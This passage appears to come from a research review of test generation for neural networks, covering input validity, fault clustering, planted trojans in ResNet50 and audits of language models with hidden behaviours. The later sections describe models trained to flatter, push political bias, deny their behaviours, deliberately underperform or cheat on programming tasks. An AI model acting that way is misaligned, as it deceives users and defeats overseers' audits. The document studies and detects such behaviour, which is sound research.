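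Rejection rates varied widely around the average. The detector rejected all of DeepConcolic's inputs. For handwritten digits, it rejected over 90% of DeepXplore's images with a covered rectangle but under 1% of those with small patches. It rejected 36 to 46% of DLFuzz's digits for three of the networks and under 1% for the fourth.

Dola and colleagues then repeated the analysis with PixelCNN++, a generative model that calculates an image's probability directly. This detector rejected all of DLFuzz's digits, including those for the fourth network. The two detectors gave opposite results on the same images, although both were nearly perfect at separating digits from clothing. The 42% figure therefore depends heavily on the choice of detector.

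The VAE can also guide the search. Dola and colleagues added the probability it assigns to an input to DeepXplore's objective, much as activation maximisation adds a regulariser. From the same seeds, this version produced 5.6 times as many valid digits and 1.6 times as many valid house numbers as the original. But they used the same VAE to guide the search and to check validity, so these gains don't show that people would find the images easier to recognise.

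### What people accept

Riccio and Tonella asked 220 people whether generated images were valid. Each generator had to produce 100 failing images of a handwritten 5, 100 of a 5 from a house number and 20 of a pizza. Two people judged each image, and Riccio and Tonella dropped any image if the two disagreed about its validity. In the table, the first figure is the share of the remaining images that people found valid, and the second is the share of valid images that kept their label. Feature Perturbations is the method of Dunn and colleagues.

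| Generator | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Pizzas |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
| Sinvad | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | not tested |

Losing the label was a bigger problem than leaving the domain. Of Sinvad's house numbers, 90% were valid, but only 9% of those still showed a 5, so about one reported failure in twelve was real. The validity figures are also somewhat too high because they leave out the images the judges disagreed on, which were about a quarter to a third of the house numbers and half of Sinvad's pizzas. An image that two people judge differently is probably not a clear test.

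People accepted all the DLFuzz digits they agreed on, but Dola and colleagues' detector accepted only about 40% of the same images. Riccio and Tonella attribute such disagreements between people and detectors to faint background noise, which people ignore but which never occurs in the training images.

They also tested SelfOracle, a detector that measures how badly a VAE reconstructs an image. It sets its threshold from the errors on the training data, here so that one training image in 10,000 would count as invalid. Across all the experiments, the two detectors matched human judgments 78% of the time.

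That figure makes the detectors look better than they are, because people accepted most of the images, so a detector that accepted every image would also score well. Excluding DeepJanus's house numbers, nearly all of which both detectors rejected, people judged 65 images invalid. SelfOracle accepted all 65, and the detector from Dola and colleagues accepted 55. On DeepXplore's digits, Dola and colleagues' detector disagreed with people about most of the images, rejecting 65 of the 75 that people accepted and accepting all 18 that they rejected.

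More recent validators use some human judgement. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) combines several image measures with active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which images people label. The combination clearly outperformed validators that used a single measure.

### Newer generative models

Better image generators have reduced the problem but not removed it. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* used the same search with three kinds of model: VAEs, diffusion models and generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN is trained to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. The search started from 100 seeds for each kind of model. The table shows, for the larger of two mutation sizes, how many of the reported failures two people confirmed as valid images with the right label.

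| Images | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| House numbers | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| Teddy bears | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| Pizzas | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

The diffusion model did best on photographs and worst on digits, possibly because it had learned from colour pictures. Larger mutations did not consistently make the tests less valid. On CIFAR-10, for example, people confirmed 29 of the diffusion model's 78 failures with small mutations and 37 of 87 with large ones. A generative model can change many pixels and still produce a recognisable image of a frog, so the size of a mutation is a poor guide to whether the test is valid.

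HyNeA, the generator in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, follows the tested network's gradient back through a diffusion model. People found the original label in 79% of its failing images, compared with 46% for the diffusion generator from the benchmark study and 29% for Mimicry, which mixes the image with one from another class. This suggests that a generator can use guidance from the tested network and still keep the label. But only 20 people took part, their agreement was modest, and the 46% comes from four images of pizzas and teddy bears. In the benchmark study, people confirmed about two thirds of the benchmark generator's failures on the same two subjects.

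*DILLEMA* (2025), which alters images with language and diffusion models, reports a much better result: only one of 300 images no longer matched its label. These 300 were a random sample of all the generated images, including those that the tested network classified correctly, so the share among the failures alone could be far higher. Suppose 10 of 1,000 images no longer match their labels and the network correctly names what they now show. These count as failures, and if the network also makes 20 real mistakes on the other images, a third of the 30 failures are false, even though only 1% of all the images have the wrong label.

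Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, examined a setting that many GANs already have. It moves an image's code $w$ towards the average code $\bar w$:

$$w' = \bar w + \psi\,(w - \bar w)$$

If one number in the code is 5, the average is 1 and $\psi$ is 0.6, the number becomes 3.4. Setting $\psi$ to 1 leaves the code unchanged, and lower values make the image more typical. For each value of $\psi$, Merabishvili and colleagues mixed the adjusted code with a rival class's code until the tested network changed its answer. Two people then judged whether each of the 25 resulting images was still a valid example of its original class. They measured diversity as the average perceptual distance between the valid images.

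| $\psi$ | Digits: valid images | Digits: diversity | CIFAR-10: valid images | CIFAR-10: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 11 of 25 | 0.194 | 13 of 25 | 0.424 |
| 0.8 | 16 of 25 | 0.215 | 16 of 25 | 0.400 |
| 0.6 | 20 of 25 | 0.152 | 17 of 25 | 0.383 |
| 0.5 | 17 of 25 | 0.143 | 16 of 25 | 0.338 |

Moderate regularisation improved validity for digits but somewhat reduced diversity. The gain on CIFAR-10 is only four images and could be due to chance. For clothing, 23 of 25 images were valid even without regularisation.

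Merabishvili and colleagues also tried lowering $\psi$ until the answer changed, without mixing. In the abstract they rank this below mixing, but in the results section they call it the most efficient way to find faults. It had a clear advantage only for clothing, where 93 seeds were enough to produce 25 valid failures.

### Whether to discard unlikely inputs

Regularisation makes tests more valid by making them more ordinary, and testers disagree about whether that is desirable. Dola and colleagues want to discard inputs that lie outside the training distribution, because training gives no reason to expect the network to be accurate on them. Developers who must sort through many meaningless failures may also stop using the generator. Such inputs also inflate coverage. In one example, DeepXplore's valid images covered 69% of a network's neurons, and adding the invalid ones raised this to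 81%, so a tester aiming for high coverage would have a reason to keep them.

Dunn and colleagues argue that a test doesn't have to look realistic. If a network recognises an odd-looking palace but labels it a castle when the sky is cloudy, its answer depends on something that shouldn't affect it. Their generator changes the activations in the early layers of BigGAN, which control properties such as shape and position, until the tested network gives a wrong answer chosen in advance.

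They planted eight faults, one per network, and generated 100 tests in each direction (palace to castle and castle to palace, for example). They then counted the tests in which the relevant property had visibly changed in the way expected from the fault.

| Planted fault | Tests that showed it, in each direction |
|---|---|
| "Alp" if the colours are strong, "volcano" if they are weak | 94%, 88% |
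| "Palace" if the sky is clear, "castle" if it is cloudy | 67%, 73% |
| "Orange" if there are leaves, "lemon" if there are none | 69%, 11% |
| "Screwdriver" if the object slopes down, "ballpoint pen" if it slopes up | 21%, 9% |

Dunn and colleagues compare these figures with 0% for methods that make tiny pixel changes. A comparison with results from a network without the planted fault would be more informative. Castles may have cloudier skies in BigGAN's training photographs, so turning a palace into a castle could darken the sky regardless of what the tested network relies on. The generator also limits what the tests can show. Dunn and colleagues suspect that the figure for lemons was 11% because BigGAN seldom generates lemons with leaves.

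They also took tests that a leading image classifier had failed and ran them on two networks trained to resist small pixel changes. These networks correctly classified 56% and 53% of the tests with pixel changes, but only 27% and 24% of the tests from BigGAN. Dunn and colleagues conclude that the two methods find different faults. Part of the gap may arise because about a fifth of their tests no longer match the original label, so a network that correctly names the new content would be marked wrong.

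Much of the dispute comes from the different purposes of testing.

| Purpose | Recognisable input needed? | Known label needed? | Likely input needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating how often the network will fail in use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finding out what it wrongly relies on | Yes | Yes | No |
| Checking its resistance to attackers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Checking a filter that should reject foreign inputs | No | No | No |

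Dola and colleagues' position suits an estimate of reliability better. A thousand failures that each occur once in a billion images add one error per million images, while a single failure that occurs once in a thousand images adds a thousand times as many. Removing unlikely inputs still isn't enough for such an estimate, because a generator searches for failures instead of sampling inputs as often as they occur. Dola and colleagues also suggest placing a detector in front of the network when it is deployed. Testers would then need to test the network only on inputs the detector accepts, and would test the detector on a wider range.

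For diagnosis, Dunn and colleagues have the stronger case, provided that people can still recognise the object. Discarding every unusual input would also remove rare but real situations, which may be missing from the training data and may be the ones a tester most wants to examine. To find out whether a fault found with an odd-looking palace also affects ordinary ones, a tester can collect normal photographs of palaces under cloudy skies and check whether the network calls them castles.

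## Whether the tests find faults that simpler methods miss

Even when every generated input is valid, the number of failures is a poor measure of the number of faults.

| Fault (made-up) | Failures from generator A | Failures from generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Short-stemmed 4 read as 9 | 100 | 4 |
| Crossed 7 read as 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Slanted 1 read as 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Narrow 0 read as 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Faint 8 read as 3 | 0 | 4 |

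Generator A found five times as many failures as generator B, but A's failures came from one fault and B's came from five. If each fault causes one error per thousand digits in use, repairing the faults B found removes five errors per thousand, compared with one for A.

### Estimating the number of faults

With a real network, nobody can fill in the first column of that table. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan and colleagues estimated the number of faults in four steps:

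1. Collect the images that the network misclassifies, from both the training and the test data.
2. Run them through the image network VGG16 to get 512 feature values for each image. Add the correct class and the predicted class.
3. Compress these 514 values into fewer dimensions, keeping similar images close together.
4. Treat each dense group of images as one fault, and discard isolated images as noise.

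For one digit network, 1,215 misclassified test images and 8,055 misclassified training images formed 85 clusters. The number of clusters depends on settings such as the minimum cluster size, which the researchers chose to make the clusters compact and well separated.

To check the clusters, they added 85% of the images in one cluster to the training data, retrained the network and tested it on the remaining 15%. On average over the ten largest clusters, accuracy on the held-out images rose from zero to 67% for one network and 69% for another. Accuracy on the other clusters rose to only 28% and 30%.

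The difference supports the method. But images in one cluster look alike and tend to share a correct label, so training on some of them should help with the rest even if the errors have different causes. Retraining on the original data alone would also show how much of the 28 to 30% comes from the extra training.

Generated images are harder to cluster. *GIST* (2023), a study of reusing generated test sets on other networks, says that clusters are unlikely to separate fault types perfectly, partly because generators add their own noise. If a generator blurs half of its images, for example, the clusters may reflect the blur rather than the type of fault.

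### Planted trojans

Testers who plant the faults themselves, as Dunn and colleagues did, don't need such estimates, because they know how many faults there are and what triggers them. In their 2023 work on feature synthesis, Casper and colleagues used planted faults to benchmark explanations. They planted 12 trojans, four of each of three types, in ResNet50, a standard ImageNet classifier.

| Type | Trigger | Examples | Success rate |
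|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted into the image | Smiley emoji on anything: "bullfrog". Strawberry on a red wolf: "goose" | 92–98% |
| Style | The whole image redrawn in another texture | Elephant skin on anything: "ice cream". Jellybeans on a piggy bank: "ruler" | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | An object already in the photograph | Fork: "cicada". Donut: "spoonbill" | 31–43% |

To plant the smiley trojan, they pasted the emoji into one in 3,000 training images and relabeled those images "bullfrog". For the fork trojan, they relabeled photographs that already contained a fork, without editing the images. Two rounds of training on this data reduced the network's accuracy on ordinary images by 2.9 percentage points. Half of the patch and style trojans work only on one class of image, like the baseball that made the network classify a whale as a shark.

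Casper and colleagues first tested 16 attribution methods on the patch trojans. This was a generous test because each method received images that already contained the trigger and only had to highlight it. They measured how well each method's heatmap correlated with the true position of the patch in 100 images, on ResNet50 and a second network, using an edge detector as the baseline. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and measures how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods, including LIME, did somewhat better than it on average.

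The measure is stricter than a test generator needs. The patch covers 4,096 of the 50,176 pixels. A heatmap that highlighted 400 pixels, all inside the patch, would have a correlation of only 0.30, even though a generator that mutated those pixels would be changing the right part of the image. Still, most methods hardly improved on the edge detector, which is a bad sign because the edge detector also highlights only part of the patch.

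### Whether people recognise the trigger

Feature synthesis methods have a harder task, because they must reconstruct the trigger without access to it. Casper and colleagues compared nine methods. Four were versions of activation maximisation, applied either to the output neuron for the wrong answer or to inner neurons. Two others, including a trojan detector called TABOR, trained patches by gradient ascent or descent on pixels. The remaining three were feature-level adversaries, a version of these that trains an entire patch generator, and SNAFUE, which searches for natural images with similar effects.

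Each method produced 100 images per trojan, and the researchers kept the ten that best met that method's objective. They then asked 1,000 people, in ten groups of 100, to pick the trigger from eight options. Nine of the groups each saw images from a single method, and the tenth saw images from all nine. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

No single method reached 50% on average. SNAFUE, both kinds of feature-level adversary, and one version of activation maximisation on the output neuron did best. Showing all the images together worked slightly better than any one method, but the difference could be due to chance. No method was generally successful on the style trojans.

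Visualising inner neurons helped people less than visualising the output neuron. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network uses many neurons together to recognise a trigger, and that images of single neurons mostly show irrelevant features. This fits what Xiaowei Huang and colleagues had argued about single neurons in their survey.

The procedure for choosing the inner neurons may also have contributed. It doubled each neuron's activation on validation images and kept the ten neurons that raised the wrong answer's score the most. A neuron that responds only to the smiley emoji would have zero activation on ordinary photographs, so doubling it would have no effect and the procedure would miss it.

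These results don't show how well people would do without a list of options. The synthesis methods were also given the wrong answer to target. With an unfamiliar network, a tester might have to repeat the search for all 1,000 classes.

A tester might find some of the trojans without synthesis. About one in 1,500 training photographs contained a fork, the natural trigger for "cicada". If forks are equally common in the 50,000 validation photographs, about 33 of those contain one, and the network should label about ten of them "cicada". A tester could find the trojan by looking through the images wrongly labelled "cicada". This would not work for the smiley emoji trigger, which ordinary photographs rarely contain.

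Casper and colleagues caution that their results rest on 12 trojans and one kind of survey. Planted triggers also tend to have unusually strong effects, so real faults may be harder to find. They don't regard failure on the benchmark as strong evidence that a method is useless.

### The 2024 competition

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports on a competition to beat the best previous score of 49%. A team led by Jieun Yun set a new record with a modified patch generator. At least one method from the benchmark or the competition helped people find each patch and natural-feature trojan, but the style trojans remained hard to find.

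The competition also had four secret natural-feature trojans, whose triggers contestants had to name themselves. They were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Yun's team and Angus Nicolson, who used the TextCAVs method, each identified all four. Two other entries found three each, and an entry using SNAFUE found only the spoon.

TextCAVs, described in *TextCAVs* (2024), tests words instead of generating images. It uses CLIP, a model that matches text with pictures, to convert a word such as "carrot" into a direction $v$ in the tested network's activations $h$. The network's sensitivity to the word is

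$$\nabla_h f_c(h)\cdot v$$

where $f_c$ is the score of the suspect class, such as "drum". A high value means that adding carrot-like activity would raise the score. However, many words have high values for harmless reasons. One way to remove them is to compare the result with that of a clean network. If the sensitivity of "drum" to "carrot" is 0.8 in the trojaned network and 0.1 in the clean one, "carrot" is a likely trigger.

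Yun's team also compared the trojaned network's predictions with a clean network's. Testers looking for natural faults don't have a clean copy, because the faults developed during ordinary training. They could compare two versions of a product, but this would miss any fault that both share.

### Language models with hidden behaviours

Researchers now run similar tests on language models, with planted behaviours instead of visual triggers. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to admit these behaviours when asked.

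An investigating agent, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, then chatted with each model. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour, and the run succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent different tools and ran the investigation 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Tools | Runs that identified the behaviour |
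|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Special ways of prompting, with the agent writing the prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same ways of prompting, with another model generating many prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The special ways of prompting, such as making the model continue raw text or write the user's next message, helped only when another language model produced a varied set of inputs. So the best tools were in effect test generators that used no explanation of the model's internals.

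Tools that read or changed the model's activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On models with the stronger kind, these tools lowered the success rate by three to four points. SAEs helped little on any type of model.

In one case, a model was biased against AI regulation, and the agent found the bias in one of 16 runs with chat alone. With an SAE, it saw active features for AI governance, asked about specific policies and found the bias in eight runs. But it found the bias in 15 runs when another model generated prompts. In a different case, the agent saw SAE features for the format of programming problems but still failed to test whether the model cheated on them.

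The comparison limited how much the agent could write, but not how often a tool could run the tested model, so the prompt generators may have benefited from more computing time. The SAE also ran on only 50 generic prompts, which might not trigger a behaviour that appears only in particular situations.

Sheshadri and colleagues describe two contests from 2025 in which human teams investigated models, with mixed results. In one, three of four teams discovered a hidden objective. In the other, inputs and outputs alone were not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

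### Explanations compared with the model's own account

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, examined more directly what explanations add to ordinary questioning. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, each using one to four of the input's ten fields. For example, a model might allow an action only if logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Some models learned to explain their rule correctly, some learned to give a false explanation, and the rest were not trained to explain it.

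An agent saw ten inputs with the model's decisions and had to predict the model's decisions on other inputs. The table shows the agent's accuracy with different kinds of additional help.

| Additional help | No trained explanation | Correct explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| RelP, a form of relevance propagation | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
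| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

When models explained themselves correctly, asking them worked best. Otherwise, RelP gave the largest gains, while SAEs gave no reliable benefit. A test generator mainly needs to know which fields to change, and RelP helped more with this. For models not trained to explain themselves, RelP raised the agent's score for naming the right fields from 61.6 to 78.4 out of 100. The score drops when the agent misses a field or names a wrong one.

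Zhong and colleagues suggest that gradient-based scores depend mostly on whether a field affects the decision. Scores from several other tools depended more on which field was being scored, regardless of the rule.

A much simpler baseline was nearly as accurate as RelP. It took a vote among decision trees that agreed with the ten examples, without using the model's internals. Its accuracy was 77.1% for models without trained explanations and 78.5% for models with false ones. But it benefited from assuming that the rule was a decision tree, which a tester could not assume about an ordinary model.

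### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

Results on planted behaviours depend on how researchers plant them. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models to prefer Italian food, mention submarines in military contexts or believe false facts about baking. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. Even so, how easily tools could detect the behaviour varied greatly with the training method. Detection was often harder when the researchers mixed the behaviour into the model's original training data, which is more realistic than adding it afterwards.

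A planted behaviour can also be too weak. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models based on the smaller Qwen3-14B. Only seven passed, meaning they showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model did. Missing a behaviour that the model hardly shows does not necessarily mean the investigator's tool is poor.

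In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) therefore studied behaviours that nobody had planted. In one case, parameter names apparently misled the language model Gemma 3 27B about a short function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The model stated the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 when the parameters were called `a` and `b`.

An agent found thousands of such cases by running models on real user prompts, looking for odd responses, and editing the prompts to see what changed them. A full investigation cost about one or two dollars and did not require access to the model's internals.

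Karvonen and colleagues then asked a second agent to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. The agent could read the conversation and, in some runs, use either an SAE or one of two tools that describe a model's activations in words. None of the three tools improved the predictions on either model tested. The agent was Claude Opus 4.8, and replacing it with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro gave similar results. An overnight search for better prompts and settings did not help either.

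The tools' output usually included both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. When an edit did change the behaviour, one tool's output included a causal link only 0.6% of the time. Planted behaviours are easier to spot than those caused by an ordinary part of the prompt, because they often activate concepts that appear nowhere in the prompt.

The agent could not run the edit or change the model's activations, since either would have come close to giving away the answer. A tester has no such restriction and can run the edited prompt. The tools could still help testers find edits that nobody has thought of, but this experiment did not measure that.

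### What a fair comparison requires

To find out whether an explanation improves a test generator, researchers should compare two generators that differ only in the explanation. Both need the same seeds, mutations, validity checks and total computing time. For example, XMutant still outperformed DeepJanus when both had equal time, but the experiment did not control for the content of the heatmaps.

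The cost of explaining can be decisive. Suppose testing one input takes time $r$ and explaining it takes time $e$. In a total time $T$, a random generator tests $T/r$ inputs and a guided one tests $T/(r+e)$. If their failure rates are $p_{\text{random}}$ and $p_{\text{guided}}$, the guided generator finds more failures only if

$$\frac{p_{\text{guided}}}{p_{\text{random}}} > 1 + \frac{e}{r}$$

If computing integrated gradients takes 50 times as long as running one test, a guided generator that does this for every test needs more than 51 times the failure rate of a random generator to find more failures in the same time. If it reuses each explanation for 100 mutations, it needs just over 1.5 times the failure rate.

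The choice of control determines what a gain can show.

| Guide used as a control | What a gain over it would suggest |
|---|---|
| None (random mutation) | Some part of the guidance helps |
| The heatmap of another image in the same class | The explanation of this particular image matters |
| A heatmap from an untrained copy of the network | What the network has learned matters |
| The network's confidence in its answer | The explanation adds something to the output |

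Shuffling the scores among the pixels is a weaker control than using another image's heatmap. Shuffling scatters the mutations over the whole image, so the real heatmap might perform better only because it concentrates changes in one place. The comparison should count the planted faults each method finds, or at least the clusters of valid failures.

### An example from neuro-symbolic fuzzing

*One Fuzzer, Many Reasoners* (Wen, Yu and colleagues, November 2026) meets many of these conditions. It covers nine combinations of system and task. In each system, a neural network recognises symbols or objects in an image and a separate reasoning component works out an answer. One system, for example, reads the digits of a Sudoku and then solves it.

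Every generator used the same seeds and mutations, and the researchers discarded any mutation that might change the correct answer. A run tested 256 variants of each of 20 seeds. The generators differed only in how they chose eight variants to mutate further after each round.

Wen and colleagues' own generator ranks the variants on five signals:

- how close a wrong answer is to beating the correct one (the output margin)
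- how uncertain the system is about what it has recognised
- how far the activations have moved from those of the seed
- how badly the recognised symbols break the rules of the task, such as a repeated digit in a Sudoku row
- how new the activations are

It converts each rank to a number $\rho_j$ between 0 and 1 and selects the variants with the highest weighted sum:

$$S = 0.35\rho_1 + 0.20\rho_2 + 0.20\rho_3 + 0.15\rho_4 + 0.10\rho_5$$

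The signals are only partly explanations. Some use the network's activations, but none identifies which part of the image or which neurons caused an answer.

The table covers four of the nine combinations and shows the share of variants that failed in each. CriticalFuzz looks for new activity in important neurons, and NSGen is the generator that describes neurons in words. Wen and colleagues adapted both to these systems.

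| Task and system | Random | CriticalFuzz | NSGen | Output margin alone | All five signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about shapes, ISED | 1.13% | 0.14% | 0.39% | 12.56% | 12.68% |
| Sudoku, ISED | 6.65% | 4.49% | 3.95% | 15.82% | 14.13% |
| Handwritten arithmetic, NASR | 3.27% | 5.96% | 18.09% | 24.82% | 22.39% |
| Finding an object from a command, NeSyCoCo | 1.07% | 5.57% | 2.25% | 9.99% | 10.21% |

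In the first row, all five signals together found about 11 times as many failures as random selection. But the output margin alone accounts for almost all of that gain, and it requires only the scores of the possible answers. The margin alone did better than the five weighted signals in six of the nine combinations. CriticalFuzz did worse than random selection in five, though only negligibly in one of them. Someone who compared the five signals only with random selection could easily have credited the activations with the improvement.

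Selecting variants by margin can also produce repetitive failures. The search continues after a failure, and a failing variant has a high margin by definition, so the generator tends to select it and produce more like it. Wen and colleagues therefore also grouped failures that had the same seed, the same wrong answer and similar activations. For this comparison, they used a version of their generator that learns the weights from earlier random runs. It found 2.7 times as many failures as TensorFuzz, the best of the existing generators they tested, but only 1.9 times as many groups (11,508 compared with 6,210).

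They don't claim that each group has a separate cause. Since failures from different seeds never share a group, a single fault that affects all 20 seeds would count as at least 20 groups.

The timing results also suggest that much of the gain comes after the first failure. Random selection found its first failure in about 26% less time than the version with learned weights, but then found failures at only a fifth of the rate. Wen and colleagues don't report the number of groups for random selection, which would help show whether their generator found more kinds of failure or mostly more examples of each kind.
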